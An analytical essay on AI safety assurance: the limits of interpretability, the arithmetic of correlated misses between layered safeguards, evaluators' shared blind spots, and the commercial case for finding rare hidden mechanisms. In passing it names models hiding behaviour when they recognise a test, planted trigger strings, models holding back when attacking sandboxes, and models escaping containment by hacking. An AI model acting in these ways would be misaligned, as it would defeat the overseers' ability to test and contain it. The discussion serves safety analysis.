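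In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from reverse engineering whole models to problems where researchers can test progress with concrete tasks. Its negative results with SAEs on harmful requests had already given it reason to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" pursuit of complete understanding as two of six research orientations. Concrete tasks quickly show whether a method works, which reconstruction scores do not. But researchers need a known answer to score a task. For rare mechanisms, they have to plant the mechanisms themselves, and a method that finds planted mechanisms may still miss real ones.

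Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in 2025. They argued that large models are complex systems, like weather or a brain, and that researchers should not expect to explain such a system by working up from its smallest parts. A model's weights can take up a terabyte or more, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out almost everything. They also thought many years of work had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study patterns of activity that correspond to high-level properties, such as honesty, just as psychologists can study the mind without tracing every neuron.

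Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against the possibility of a complete account that a person could check, but weaker against partial explanations, since the account of why Haiku invented a paper used a few groups of latents out of 30 million. The high-level approach they prefer is no better for rare dangers, because it also depends on examples that trigger the mechanism. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

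### When safeguards miss the same dangers

Nanda's portfolio works best if its layers fail in different cases. Suppose that two safeguards each miss a share $m$ of dangers, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each misses 10%, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Share of dangers that both miss |
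|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A mediocre safeguard can therefore add more protection than a good one if its misses overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. If the first safeguard misses 10% of cases, adding a second that misses the same 10% leaves the total unchanged, while adding one that independently misses 60% reduces it to 6%.

Adding more safeguards also doesn't help with a danger that none of them can detect. Suppose that no safeguard can detect 5% of dangers, for example because they depend on a trigger that no test includes, and that each safeguard independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall, two together miss about 5.3%, and five together still miss 5%. If the 10% miss rates were fully independent, five safeguards together would miss only 1 in 100,000.

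Whether interpretability fails in the same cases as behavioural testing depends on the danger. It should help most with a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, since that recognition may be visible in the activations, as it apparently was in Opus 4.7. If a planted string triggers the dangerous behaviour, reading activations on ordinary text will miss the mechanism, just as reading outputs will. Containment can limit the harm in both cases, because a sandbox restricts what the model can do whether or not anyone has found the mechanism. It can fail for a different reason, if the model is good enough at hacking to escape.

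Developers' safeguards share several sources of error. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7 to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, which flagged time pressure and unresolved questions. That criticism was useful, but one critic of the later Opus 4.8 card argued that when evaluators come largely from the same family as the model being evaluated, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models attack them. If those models share a blind spot, or hold back, the sandbox will look safer than it is. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time, which is one reason the reviewers of DeepMind's case reject its comparison between AI systems and human employees.

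### Will customers pay for work on rare mechanisms?

Commercial demand could fund much of this research. Amodei argues that companies don't use AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its mistakes, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. The law also prevents some uses, such as mortgage assessments, which lenders have to be able to explain. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and encouraged competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. Buyers may also start to ask for evidence. Barrett and colleagues conclude from their robotics example that companies would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into the safety case for their own product, but that developers don't currently provide one.

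Developers also have their own reasons to rule out rare dangerous behaviour. OpenAI reported that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt its competitive position. A company that could rule out dangerous behaviour in advance would lose less time to such pauses. Rare failures can also be ruinous for the company responsible, as when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million.

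The counterargument is that customers pay for improvements they can see. A buyer can confirm with several hundred questions that a developer has cut a model's rate of invented citations from 5% to 2%, but the buyer's tests will look the same after the developer removes a mechanism that acts on one input in 100 million. A lender who has to explain a refused mortgage needs an account of one ordinary decision, which doesn't require a search for mechanisms that have never acted. The tools for explaining common behaviour and finding rare mechanisms overlap, but better debugging needs better coverage of common features, and explaining a mortgage decision doesn't require a dictionary with ten billion latents.

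The budget also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a hidden mechanism would cause a loss of $1 billion. If the developer believes the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, enough to pay for a few researchers. If it believes the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 million a year. A clean audit can't show which estimate is closer if its detection rate is unknown. The developer has less reason to spend either amount if the losses fall on others, as they mostly did when CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers.

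OpenAI argues that common standards would let developers keep building more capable models without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage, which implies that cautious developers are at a disadvantage now. Amodei asked academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability, and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want governments to require the interpretability tests themselves, because the practice was so immature that it was unclear what a law should require.
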